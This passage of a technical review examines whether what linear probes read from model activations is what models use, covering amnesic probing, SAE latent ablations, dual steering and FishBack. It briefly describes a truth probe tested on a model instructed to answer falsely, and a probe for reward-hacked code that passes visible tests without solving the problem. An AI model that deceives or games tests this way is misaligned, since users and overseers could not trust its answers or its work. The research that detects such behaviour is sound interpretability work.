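They deleted each property by the usual method of repeatedly training a probe and removing the directions it uses. They first did this to the output of BERT's last layer, so only the word-prediction step followed the edit.

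They also ran two controls. The first removed an equal number of random directions, to measure how much damage comes from losing dimensions of any kind. The second gave the model the true labels back and retrained the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

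| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of guessing the most common label | Word prediction after deletion | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
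| Phrase end | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting part-of-speech information at this point did far more damage than deleting random directions, so BERT relied on it there. Probes could also read phrase boundaries well, but deleting those did no damage. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret because the deletion removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage.

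Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion. This is weak evidence, because they tested only six properties and the number of directions removed varied from 22 to 738. The phrase boundaries are a better example, but in this experiment BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers masked the word, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and deleting phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%. Deleting random directions instead left it at 57.5% and 57.3%, respectively. So BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess the word.

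The effect can also differ greatly between kinds of words, which an average doesn't show. When words were masked, deleting part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

The researchers then deleted properties from earlier layers and found that probes could often still recover them from later layers. With unmasked words, deleting part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. Either the linear deletion left some of the information behind in nonlinear form, or the later layers reconstructed it from context.

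A model may not depend most on a property at the layer where a probe reads it best. When words were masked, deleting part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read that information accurately only towards the last layers.

### Tokens that carry a count

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between the information that can be read out of a model and the information it uses. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, to count black shapes. The classifier computes its answer from an additional summary token, called CLS.

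Activation patching copies a token's activation from one input's forward pass into another's at the same layer. When one image contained shapes A and B and a second contained only A, copying A's activation from the first image into the second in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Shape A was present in both images, so its activation must have carried some information about the total number of shapes.

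Yet linear probes could not read the total accurately from the shape tokens in those layers. In the final layers, they could read it with over 90% accuracy, but patching the shape tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token passed 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The shape tokens in the final layers are a convincing case of information that can be read out but isn't used, because little computation remains that could carry it to the CLS token, and none remains after the last layer. The CLS token in the middle layers is harder to interpret. Later layers were probably still adding information from the shape tokens, and this could have overridden the patched value. So the model might have used the count already in the CLS token without depending on it.

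Conversely, the shape tokens influenced the answer even though the probes could not read the count from them, possibly because the tokens stored it nonlinearly or only roughly. In one image with three shapes, patching a single token raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The probes may also have had too few training images (about 750), although that number was enough for the CLS token. The study covered one small model, artificial images and 20 image pairs.

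A researcher who chose the shape tokens with the highest probe accuracy would have edited them where edits had no effect.

Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence in their robot study. A concept is *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from data like its training data. It is *strongly decodable* if the same probe still works after the researcher changes the inputs that determine the concept. It is *steerable* if editing the activation along the probe's direction produces the same behaviour as changing those inputs would.

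The study concludes that task progress is strongly decodable but not steerable, though it tested these claims on two different probes. The probe whose output changed with the instructions was retrained at layer 10 and had an R² of only 0.33. The steering experiment used the probe from the first layer, whose output did not change with the instructions. The study therefore doesn't show whether a strongly decodable direction can fail to steer.

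### Splitting a truth probe into latents

A probe's direction can affect the output even if the model uses only part of what the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each factual statement. In layer 20, the probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

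They then used an SAE with 16,384 latents to split the probe into parts. If latent $i$ has strength $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, then, apart from a constant and the reconstruction error,

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i).$$

They ranked the latents by $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each latent's direction, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each latent. This sensitivity is the average of $|\partial M/\partial f_i|$ over the statements, where $M$ is the score for "True" minus the score for "False". The top 100 latents in the two rankings had 12 in common. That is more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance, but the other 88 latents in each list were different.

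Finally, they ablated sets of 16 latents by subtracting each $f_i d_i$ from the activation, then ran the later layers:

| Latents ablated | Answers changed | Relative change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected to reproduce the probe's output | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the sensitivity ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
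| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents high in both rankings changed twice as many answers as the top 16 in the probe's ranking, but changed the probe's output less than a third as much. The probe therefore responds strongly to some latents that have little effect on the answer. On statements held out from the ranking, latents high in both rankings still did better than latents high only in the probe's, but by a smaller margin (12.2% against 8.5%).

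However, the most effective set used no information from the later layers. To find it, the researchers learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each latent, so that the weighted latents reproduced the probe's output while a penalty kept the weights small. This takes into account how strongly each latent fires, which the two rankings do not. Ablating latent $i$ changes the probe's output by about $-f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ and the model's margin by roughly

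$$-f_i\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial f_i}.$$

A latent can be at the top of either ranking and still have almost no effect when ablated, because it rarely fires on these statements. Much of the apparent gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses came from ranking latents poorly, and activations alone were enough to improve the ranking.

Tiwari and colleagues' best set of latents had the largest effect on both the probe and the model's behaviour, although they suggest that larger effects on the probe go with smaller effects on behaviour. The ablations didn't make the model more honest. Ablating latents from both rankings in a test of 800 statements changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

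The method was also tested on a reward-hacking probe in Qwen3-8B, meant to detect code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Only 26% of the probe's margin remained in the SAE's reconstruction, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 selected latents changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the original activations. Testing only on the reconstruction would have greatly overstated how well these latents explained the probe.

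### Latents that respond to words and latents that produce them

Researchers usually label an SAE latent by looking at the text it fires on. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that these labels are a poor basis for choosing latents for steering, because a latent that responds to a word may not make the model write it.

Each latent gets two scores, both based on the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the latent's decoder direction. This shows which tokens the direction would favour if no other layers came in between. The *input score* is the fraction of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its top 20 logit-lens tokens.

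To compute the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strengthen the latent by ten times the strength of the most active latent. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}} .$$

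A score near 1 means that strengthening the latent makes the model almost certain to produce one of the expected tokens.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both.

A low output score doesn't mean that a latent is unused. One latent in layer 8 had an output score close to zero. It fired on "primary", and its top logit-lens tokens were forms of that word. When the researchers greatly strengthened it, the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". The later layers used the latent as information about the previous word, not as an instruction to write "primary".

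The researchers then tested the score on *AxBench*. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 (a factor of about 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31 (about 1.2). The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had published, rather than to their own unfiltered results.

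Filtering out latents also removes their concepts, so the filtered average covers only concepts with promising latents. The published score for ReFT-r1 (0.630 in layer 20 and 0.401 in layer 31) covers all concepts in the benchmark. These results are good evidence that a latent's effect on the output helps predict whether it will steer well, but they don't show that SAEs can steer every concept in the benchmark as well as supervised methods can.

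*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to select them for steering. But latents whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, so a probe may help find useful latents that the correlations miss.

### Does a latent have one effect?

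A latent that affects the output may affect it differently in different contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They ablate one latent in many contexts, record how the logits (the scores for every possible next token) change, and test whether the changes share a direction.

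Let $z^{(c)}$ be the latent strengths in context $c$, $D$ the SAE's decoder, and $g_c$ the later layers up to the logits, with the rest of the prompt fixed. If $e_j$ is the vector with a 1 for latent $j$ and zeros elsewhere, the effect of removing latent $j$ is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = g_c\!\left(D\big(z^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} e_j\big)\right) - g_c\!\left(D\big(z^{(c)}\big)\right).$$

The edit adds $-z_j^{(c)} d_j$ to the activation, so its direction is the same in every context. For small edits, the effect on the logits is about $-z_j^{(c)} J_c\, d_j$, where $J_c$ is the Jacobian of the later layers in context $c$. If $J_c$ were the same in every context, all the effects would point the same way, so differences in their direction come from the later layers.

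FEGA scales each effect to length 1, which gives vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and computes their average cosine similarity:

$$C_{\text{ray}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i^\top v_k .$$

A value near 1 means that removing the latent has nearly the same kind of effect every time. If the effects don't share one direction, FEGA checks for simpler patterns, such as opposite effects along one axis or effects that occupy only a few dimensions.

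Hoang and colleagues compared ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents and trained on activations after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size. They first selected latents that helped control which country the model associated with a city. They used up to 64 contexts per latent and excluded latents with fewer than eight usable contexts, so the percentages below are shares of the remaining latents.

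| SAE | Latents analysed | One direction | Few dimensions or similar structure | Diffuse or unresolved | No category fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 0.1% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 61.7% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 1.2% | 36.3% | 23.7% | 37.8% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 0.3% | 30.3% | 25.8% | 43.4% |

In each SAE, fewer than 1% of the latents had opposite effects along one axis or several distinct directions.

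The researchers also selected latents that were active in nearly all examples of four tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. This gave 239 combinations of latent and task. Only three had effects in one direction, and another three in a few dimensions. Seventy-four were diffuse or unresolved, and 159 fitted no category.

The model still used these latents. In a task that required finding a label defined earlier in the prompt, ablating nine TopK latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The lack of a fixed effect on the logits makes sense for such latents, because copying "apple" must favour a different token from copying "car".

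So an SAE can find something the model uses and still not provide a reliable steering vector. This supports the application version of the first explanation, that edits fail when they rely on a direction having the same effect everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the fitting version, because a latent for "copy the earlier word" might be exactly the variable the model uses even though its effect depends on the word.

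A latent with inconsistent effects can still be useful for steering. Suppose that each time a latent is removed, the effect has a component of length 1 that lowers the score of "France", plus a component of length 3 in a new direction perpendicular to all the other components. The average cosine similarity between effects is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. Such a latent could steer towards "France" but would have large and unpredictable off-target effects.

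The large "no category" groups also make it hard to say how common diffuse effects are, because these latents failed every test for a known pattern but may not have diffuse effects. Hoang and colleagues counted any non-negligible change in the logits, so rounding errors may have made some weak latents look less consistent than they are.

### What ablation can and cannot show

Ablation can miss information that a model uses if the model has a backup. Suppose two parts of an activation, $a$ and $b$, both equal 1, and the output is $\min(1, a+b)$. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so ablating them one at a time would suggest that the model uses neither, but removing both reduces the output to 0.

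*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that backups can compensate for a part that is ablated or silenced. When researchers ablate attention heads in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. In mice, brain activity that prepared a movement quickly recovered after researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region, but not when they silenced both sides. Ablating sets of latents together helps because it can also remove the backups, although researchers can rarely be sure that they have found them all.

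Ablating a latent can also have a large effect even if later layers don't normally rely on it, because setting it to zero may create an activation that the model would never normally produce and so disrupt those layers. Delisle and Tan's cancelling latents are an example. Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" and that ablating the latents high in both rankings removed only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. These checks make general damage less likely, but they don't show that the edited activations were normal.

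Patching is less artificial because each copied activation comes from a real input, but the combination can still be unnatural. In the counting study, for example, patching put a token from an image with two shapes among tokens from an image with one.

SAE ablations have a further problem, because the reconstruction differs from the original activation. If a researcher compares the ablated reconstruction with the original activation $h$, the total change is

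$$D(z - z_j e_j) - h = -z_j d_j - e, \qquad e = h - D(z).$$

The effect of removing the latent is therefore mixed with the effect of removing the reconstruction error $e$. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the latent and one without. But later layers may respond differently to the latent when the rest of the activation is also a reconstruction.

Tiwari and colleagues instead subtract the latents from the original activation, which leaves $e$, the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, unchanged. But $e$ may still contain the concept, as it probably did for the reward-hacking probe. So if ablating the latents has no effect on the model's output, the model may still be using the concept through $e$.

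## Steering with a probe once the later layers are taken into account

If steering with a probe fails because it ignores $g$, keeping the probe but using $g$ to choose the edit should work better. Park and colleagues tested this at the last layer, where it is easiest because $g$ is just one matrix multiplication and a softmax, so a researcher can calculate the effect of any edit exactly. Their method, dual steering, represents the activation in a different form, in which adding the probe vector moves probability between tokens.

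### Two descriptions of one prediction

Each token $y$ has an output embedding $\gamma_y$, which is a row of the unembedding matrix. The token's score is $h^\top\gamma_y$, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_h(y) = \exp\big(h^\top\gamma_y - A(h)\big), \qquad A(h) = \log\sum_{y'}\exp\big(h^\top\gamma_{y'}\big).$$

The term $A(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Park and colleagues measure how much the predictions from two activations differ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

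$$D(P_h \,\|\, P_{h'}) = \sum_y P_h(y)\log\frac{P_h(y)}{P_{h'}(y)},$$

which is zero for identical distributions and large when $h'$ gives low probability to tokens that are likely under $h$. For a softmax, the logarithm equals $(h-h')^\top\gamma_y + A(h') - A(h)$. Averaging this over the tokens gives

$$D(P_h \,\|\, P_{h'}) = A(h') - A(h) - \phi(h)^\top(h'-h), \qquad \phi(h) = \sum_y P_h(y)\,\gamma_y .$$

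The vector $\phi(h)$ is also the gradient of $A$ at $h$, so the divergence is the gap between the value of $A$ at $h'$ and its straight-line extrapolation from $h$. For a convex function such as $A$, this gap is called a Bregman divergence.

Park and colleagues call $\phi(h)$ the dual coordinate of $h$. It is the expected output embedding, the average of all the output embeddings weighted by their probabilities. The activation and the dual coordinate describe the same prediction, but a straight line in one is usually a curve in the other. For example, in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images, the most likely image halfway between the activations for "a black dog" and "a white dog" is a black-and-white dog. Halfway between the dual coordinates, the prediction is an even mixture of the two original predictions, so black dogs and white dogs both remain likely.

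### What goes wrong when the probe vector is added to the activation

The probe vector $w$ is the same kind of object as $\gamma_y$ and $\phi(h)$, but a different kind from $h$, so adding $w$ to $h$ creates the type mismatch that Park and colleagues object to. The mismatch matters because it makes the result of steering depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose an engineer multiplied the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and divided the first coordinate of every output embedding by 10. The model's predictions would stay the same, but the probe's first weight would be 10 times smaller. Adding $w$ to an activation would then change the first coordinate by only a hundredth as much as before, relative to that coordinate's size.

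The sentence opening "He is my" shows what this does to the output. Suppose there are only three possible next words, with output embeddings

$$\gamma_{\text{father}} = (0,0), \qquad \gamma_{\text{mother}} = (1,0), \qquad \gamma_{\text{friend}} = (0.8,\,1),$$

and the activation gives "father" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. The probe $w = (1,0)$ is exact, because $w^\top h$ is the logarithm of the odds of "mother" against "father". The goal is to reverse those odds from 1:8 to 8:1, which requires the probe's output to rise by about 4.16.

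| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Add $4.16\,w$ to the activation | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Add $0.7\,w$ to the dual coordinate | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both edits reverse the odds, but the first nearly triples the probability of "friend", because the embedding of "friend" happens to overlap with $w$. The second adds $0.7\,w$ to the average embedding. Since $w = \gamma_{\text{mother}} - \gamma_{\text{father}}$, this amounts to moving 0.7 of the probability from "father" to "mother", which leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged. This edit changes the activation by about $(4.16, -1.25)$. The drop in the second coordinate cancels the boost that the change in the first coordinate gives to "friend".

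### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem behind dual steering starts from an activation $h_0$ and considers every activation at which the probe gives some chosen output $r$. If one of them, $\hat h$, has the smallest divergence $D(P_{h_0}\,\|\,P_{\hat h})$, then

$$\phi(\hat h) = \phi(h_0) + t\,w$$

for some number $t$. The proof is short. At the minimum, moving $\hat h$ slightly in any direction that leaves the probe's output unchanged cannot reduce the divergence. The gradient of the divergence is $\phi(\hat h) - \phi(h_0)$, so this difference must be perpendicular to all those directions, and only multiples of $w$ are.

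This shows that dual steering changes the whole prediction as little as possible. To show that it also preserves everything except the concept, Park and colleagues need two more assumptions. First, the probe must be valid everywhere, so that $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ is the true probability of the concept at every activation, including ones that no text produces. Second, the concept must factorise from the rest of the prediction. The vocabulary contains pairs such as "father" and "mother" or "uncle" and "aunt", as well as words such as "friend" that belong to no pair. The male-to-female odds must be the same in every pair, so that each paired word's probability is the probability of its pair multiplied by the probability of its gender.

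Under these assumptions, the divergence splits into two parts:

$$D(P_{h_0}\,\|\,P_h) = m_0\,D(\text{concept}) + D(\text{everything else}),$$

where $m_0$ is the total probability of the paired words before steering. Fixing the probe's output fixes the first part, so minimising the total also minimises the second. In the three-word example, the first part is 1.46 for both edits. The second is 0.10 when the researcher adds $w$ to the activation and zero with dual steering.

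In practice, a researcher can't always jump straight to the new dual coordinate, because an average of output embeddings can't lie outside the region they span. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps. A small change $\Delta h$ in the activation changes the dual coordinate by about $H\,\Delta h$, where $H$ is the covariance of the output embeddings under the current prediction. Each step solves

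$$(H + \alpha I)\,\Delta h = \varepsilon\,w$$

for a small $\varepsilon$. The term $\alpha I$ is there because $H$ loses information when the prediction is too confident. If only "father" and "uncle" have any probability, $H$ contains nothing about the difference between "father" and "mother". The extra term first spreads the probability over more words, and after that the steps can follow the concept.

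### Tests on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B with web text and more than 300 word pairs. The concepts were three changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and a change from English to French. They also tested it on MetaCLIP-2, using images instead of words, with concepts that included dog to cat in photographs and yellow to green in pictures of coloured shapes. Their two probes were both differences of means, one computed from activations and the other from dual coordinates.

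As they raised the target concept's probability towards 1, they measured three side effects: how much probability shifted from the paired words to unrelated ones, how far the distribution over everything else moved (as a KL divergence), and how much its ranking changed. Ordinary and dual steering both reached the target, but dual steering had smaller side effects overall on all three measures.

In one example, where the text ended with "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", adding the probe vector to the activation shifted a lot of probability to "to" before the target verbs became the most likely. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In another example, which steered the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, ordinary steering made a picture of a cat *and* a dog the most likely image partway through.

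Ordinary steering came much closer when the vector was a difference of mean activations. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the paired words nearly constant and preserved the rest of the distribution about as well, measured by KL divergence. The ranking could still change a lot. This makes sense because a difference between two activations is the right kind of object to add to an activation. It also fits the *AxBench* result that a difference of means steers better than probe weights.

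The validity assumption didn't hold in these experiments, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to these probes. Activations on the dual steering path usually had a lower probability of the target concept than natural activations with the same probe output. This can happen with any method that minimises disruption while raising a probe's output. If the output can rise without the concept changing, an edit that does this disrupts the prediction very little, so the method will tend to produce it. Dual steering still did less harm than ordinary steering at the same concept probability.

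### Carrying the output metric back to earlier layers

Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, where dual steering doesn't apply exactly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea by tracing each small edit forward to the last layer. For a small change $\Delta$ in the last activation, the divergence is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta .$$

Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the layers between the edit and the last activation. A small edit $\delta$ at the earlier layer arrives as a change of about $J\delta$, so its cost is

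$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = J^\top H J .$$

The matrix $G$ is the *pullback metric*. It assigns each edit a length according to how much it changes the prediction, which may have little to do with its ordinary length. Among all edits that change the probe's output by $\rho$, the cheapest is

$$\delta^* = \frac{\rho\,G^{-1}w}{w^\top G^{-1}w}.$$

Haufe's correction has the same form, with the covariance $\Sigma$ of the activations in place of $G^{-1}$.

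Suppose that

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = (1, 1),$$

and the researcher wants to raise the probe's output by 0.1. The shortest edit in the ordinary sense is $(0.05, 0.05)$, and its cost is

$$\tfrac12\,(100\times 0.05^2 + 0.05^2) \approx 0.126 .$$

Since $G^{-1}w = (0.01, 1)$, the corrected edit is about $(0.001, 0.099)$. It raises the probe's output by the same 0.1 but changes the model's output by only about 0.005, because nearly all of the edit is along the coordinate that affects the model's output less.

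The improvement is about 25-fold, the most any probe could gain with this $G$. If $w$ pointed along either axis, the two edits would be identical. The correction therefore helps only if $w$ combines sensitive and insensitive directions.

Wang and colleagues found that the outputs of real models are much more sensitive to some directions than to others. In GPT-2 Small, the output depended mainly on the equivalent of 18 to 131 directions out of 768, depending on the layer. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the number was about three to six out of 4,096, although they estimated this from only the 50 most important directions.

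### What FishBack gains and what it costs

Wang and colleagues used the same kind of test as Park and colleagues, on three changes of verb form. They steered each sentence until the probability of the target form, relative to the base form, reached 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. They compared methods by how much each disturbed the distribution over all other words. They compared two methods on a sentence only when both reached the same target.

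FishBack disturbed the other words less than each of five existing steering methods did. On GPT-2 Small, the median disturbance from the other methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times as large as FishBack's. At the early and middle layers of the two larger models, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as large. Compared with the best of the five methods for each case, FishBack disturbed the other words less about 65% of the time.

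Two further comparisons replaced $G$ and kept the vector $w$. One used the identity matrix, which amounts to adding a multiple of $w$. The other used the output metric $H$ at the earlier layer without carrying it back through $J$. Values above 1 favour FishBack:

| Model | Disturbance when adding $w$, relative to FishBack | Disturbance when using $H$ without $J$, relative to FishBack |
|---|---|---|
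| GPT-2 Small | 1.30 | 1.35 to 2.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.79 | 0.98 to 1.33, not significant |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.45 | 1.41 to 3.56 |

The first column of results pools the early and middle layers for the larger models, and the second gives the range across all the layers tested.

Using $H$ without $J$ disturbed the other words significantly more than FishBack did on GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, the version without $J$ reached only 22–37% of the targets, and each layer had only 5 to 18 cases in which both methods reached all four targets. A looser comparison that required one shared target gave ratios of 1.11 to 2.98, but few of the individual results were significant.

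The two columns come from different sets of cases, so they don't show whether it is better to use $H$ without $J$ or to add $w$. When Wang and colleagues compared these two methods directly, they found no statistically significant difference on the larger models, and adding $w$ did less harm at three of the four layers of GPT-2 Small.

Omitting $J$ did more harm at the later layers, although $J$ should matter less there and makes no difference at the last layer. Wang and colleagues have no explanation for this, but part of it may come from how they apply the edit. They found that $G^{-1}w$ could have such a small component along $w$ that reaching the target took impractically large steps. They therefore use only the direction of the part of $G^{-1}w$ perpendicular to $w$, and fix the cosine similarity between the edit and $w$ at 0.5 in the larger models and 0.3 in GPT-2 Small.

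This rule can change the edit a lot. In the two-coordinate example, requiring a similarity of 0.5 gives an edit of about $(-0.037, 0.137)$ and raises the harm from 0.005 to 0.076. In the larger models, the direction computed from $H$ alone had a similarity of 0.90 to 0.95 with $w$, so it was nearly the same as ordinary steering. The rule then enlarged its small component perpendicular to $w$ until the similarity fell to 0.5. Some of the harm in the last column of the table may therefore come from the rule rather than from leaving out the Jacobian.

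The advantage over adding $w$ also disappeared about three quarters of the way through the larger models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more equal sensitivities at those layers. Their explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the ratio of the largest to the smallest measured sensitivity fell from 18,000 at the middle layer to 2,900 at the deepest layer tested. But in Llama-3-8B, most of the advantage was lost even though the ratio barely changed between those layers (from 4,000 to 3,900).

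FishBack also needs far more computation than adding a fixed vector. For an 8-billion-parameter model, computing $J$ in full would take thousands of separate calculations at every step, so the method never forms $J$ or $G$ and only computes products of $G$ with chosen vectors. Each case needs 140 such products before steering begins, and each product takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. Each of the 30 steering steps then takes about as much computation as two more forward passes. In the larger models, the researchers kept $J$ fixed at its starting value because re-estimating it at every step took about 30 times as much computation and gave worse results.

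The measurements cover only the next word. Since $G$ depends on the activation, steering a long answer would presumably require recalculating it at each token. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because they have proved that no other edit is smaller as measured by $G$. But that measure is an approximation for small edits, and it covers only the immediate prediction. Verb endings are also a convenient case because the concept appears directly in the next word. The results are therefore weak evidence about how well the method would steer a model towards honesty over a whole paragraph.

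### A better edit does not make a better probe

Dual steering and FishBack both start with an existing probe and change how to use it, so their results support the application version of the claim about $g$ more than the fitting version.

Taking $g$ into account can't make a network respond to a feature it doesn't use, as Network B from the earlier two-network example shows. Its activations are $h = (s+n,\;n)$, but it outputs only $n$, so changing the first coordinate doesn't affect its output. The probe for $s$ is $w = (1,-1)$. Steering that accounts for $g$ therefore adds $(\rho, 0)$, which raises the probe's output by $\rho$ and leaves the network's output unchanged. This avoids the side effect on $n$ that ordinary steering would have had.

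FishBack avoids this problem by starting from the last layer instead of an ordinary middle-layer probe. Wang and colleagues fit a difference of means there and carry it back with the Jacobian, so that $w = J^\top w_{\text{last}}$. In network B, such a vector would always be a multiple of $(0, 1)$, the direction to which the output responds. The vector $w$ therefore already reflects the later layers before $G$ is applied, even in the comparison that simply adds $w$. The experiment shows that a better metric improves steering with such a vector. It doesn't test whether the metric would also fix steering with a probe trained on middle-layer activations in the usual way, such as the robot probe for task progress.

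### Predicting side effects before steering

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how steering one behaviour would change others, without doing any steering. They used ordinary probes and asked whether an approximation of the later layers makes the probes more informative.

To get the true effects, they steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with difference-of-means vectors for about 50 behaviours each. Another language model rated the resulting text on 67 behaviours, from conciseness to refusal. In 33% to 50% of the pairs of behaviours, steering one had a significant side effect on the other.

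Many effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict these asymmetries, because it is the same whichever vector is used to steer.

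A probe offers a way out, because the vector that steers one behaviour and the probe that detects another play different roles. The simplest forecast, the direct probe, is $w_j^\top v_i$, where $v_i$ is the vector for the steered behaviour and $w_j$ is the probe for the other one. This ignores what the layers between the edit and the probe do to $v_i$. Ong and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map $T$ that predicts the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the edited layer, using 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model. Their forecast is

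$$w_j^\top T v_i .$$

The map only roughly approximates $g$. It covers only a few layers and is estimated from how activations vary together in unsteered text, which may not match how they respond to an edit.

They compared the forecasts with the measured effects by rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. They left out behaviours that probes couldn't detect reliably, and hid the measurements for either the steered behaviour or the affected one:

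| Forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct probe, new steered behaviour | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| With the map, new steered behaviour | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Direct probe, new affected behaviour | 0.223 | 0.290 | 0.240 |
| With the map, new affected behaviour | 0.269 | 0.341 | 0.365 |

The map improved all six results in the table, but its advantage is less secure than they suggest. With all 67 behaviours included, the direct probe did slightly better than the map on Gemma-3-12B in both tests (0.319 against 0.299, and 0.247 against 0.227). An earlier version of the map, with a fixed penalty on large weights, had also done worse than the direct probe on that model, and the researchers began tuning the penalty after seeing that result. The clearest gains were on Qwen2.5-7B, where the map helped on both sets of behaviours.

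The forecasts were more useful for predicting the direction of an effect than its size. Among the 10% of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But plain similarity between steering vectors was right 66–75% of the time, and in a matched comparison the difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance. Knowing which behaviours usually change a lot was better than the forecasts for finding the largest side effects. The ratings are also uncertain. A second language model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, the two sets of ratings reached the level of agreement the researchers had required on only four.

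Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Ong and colleagues steered the models, measured how the later activations changed, and applied the same probes to those changes. This removed any error from the map, but the correlation for new steered behaviours rose only on Gemma-3-12B, from 0.393 to 0.447, and fell slightly on the other two models. The probes were trained on ordinary text, and steering may have produced activations unlike any in their training data.

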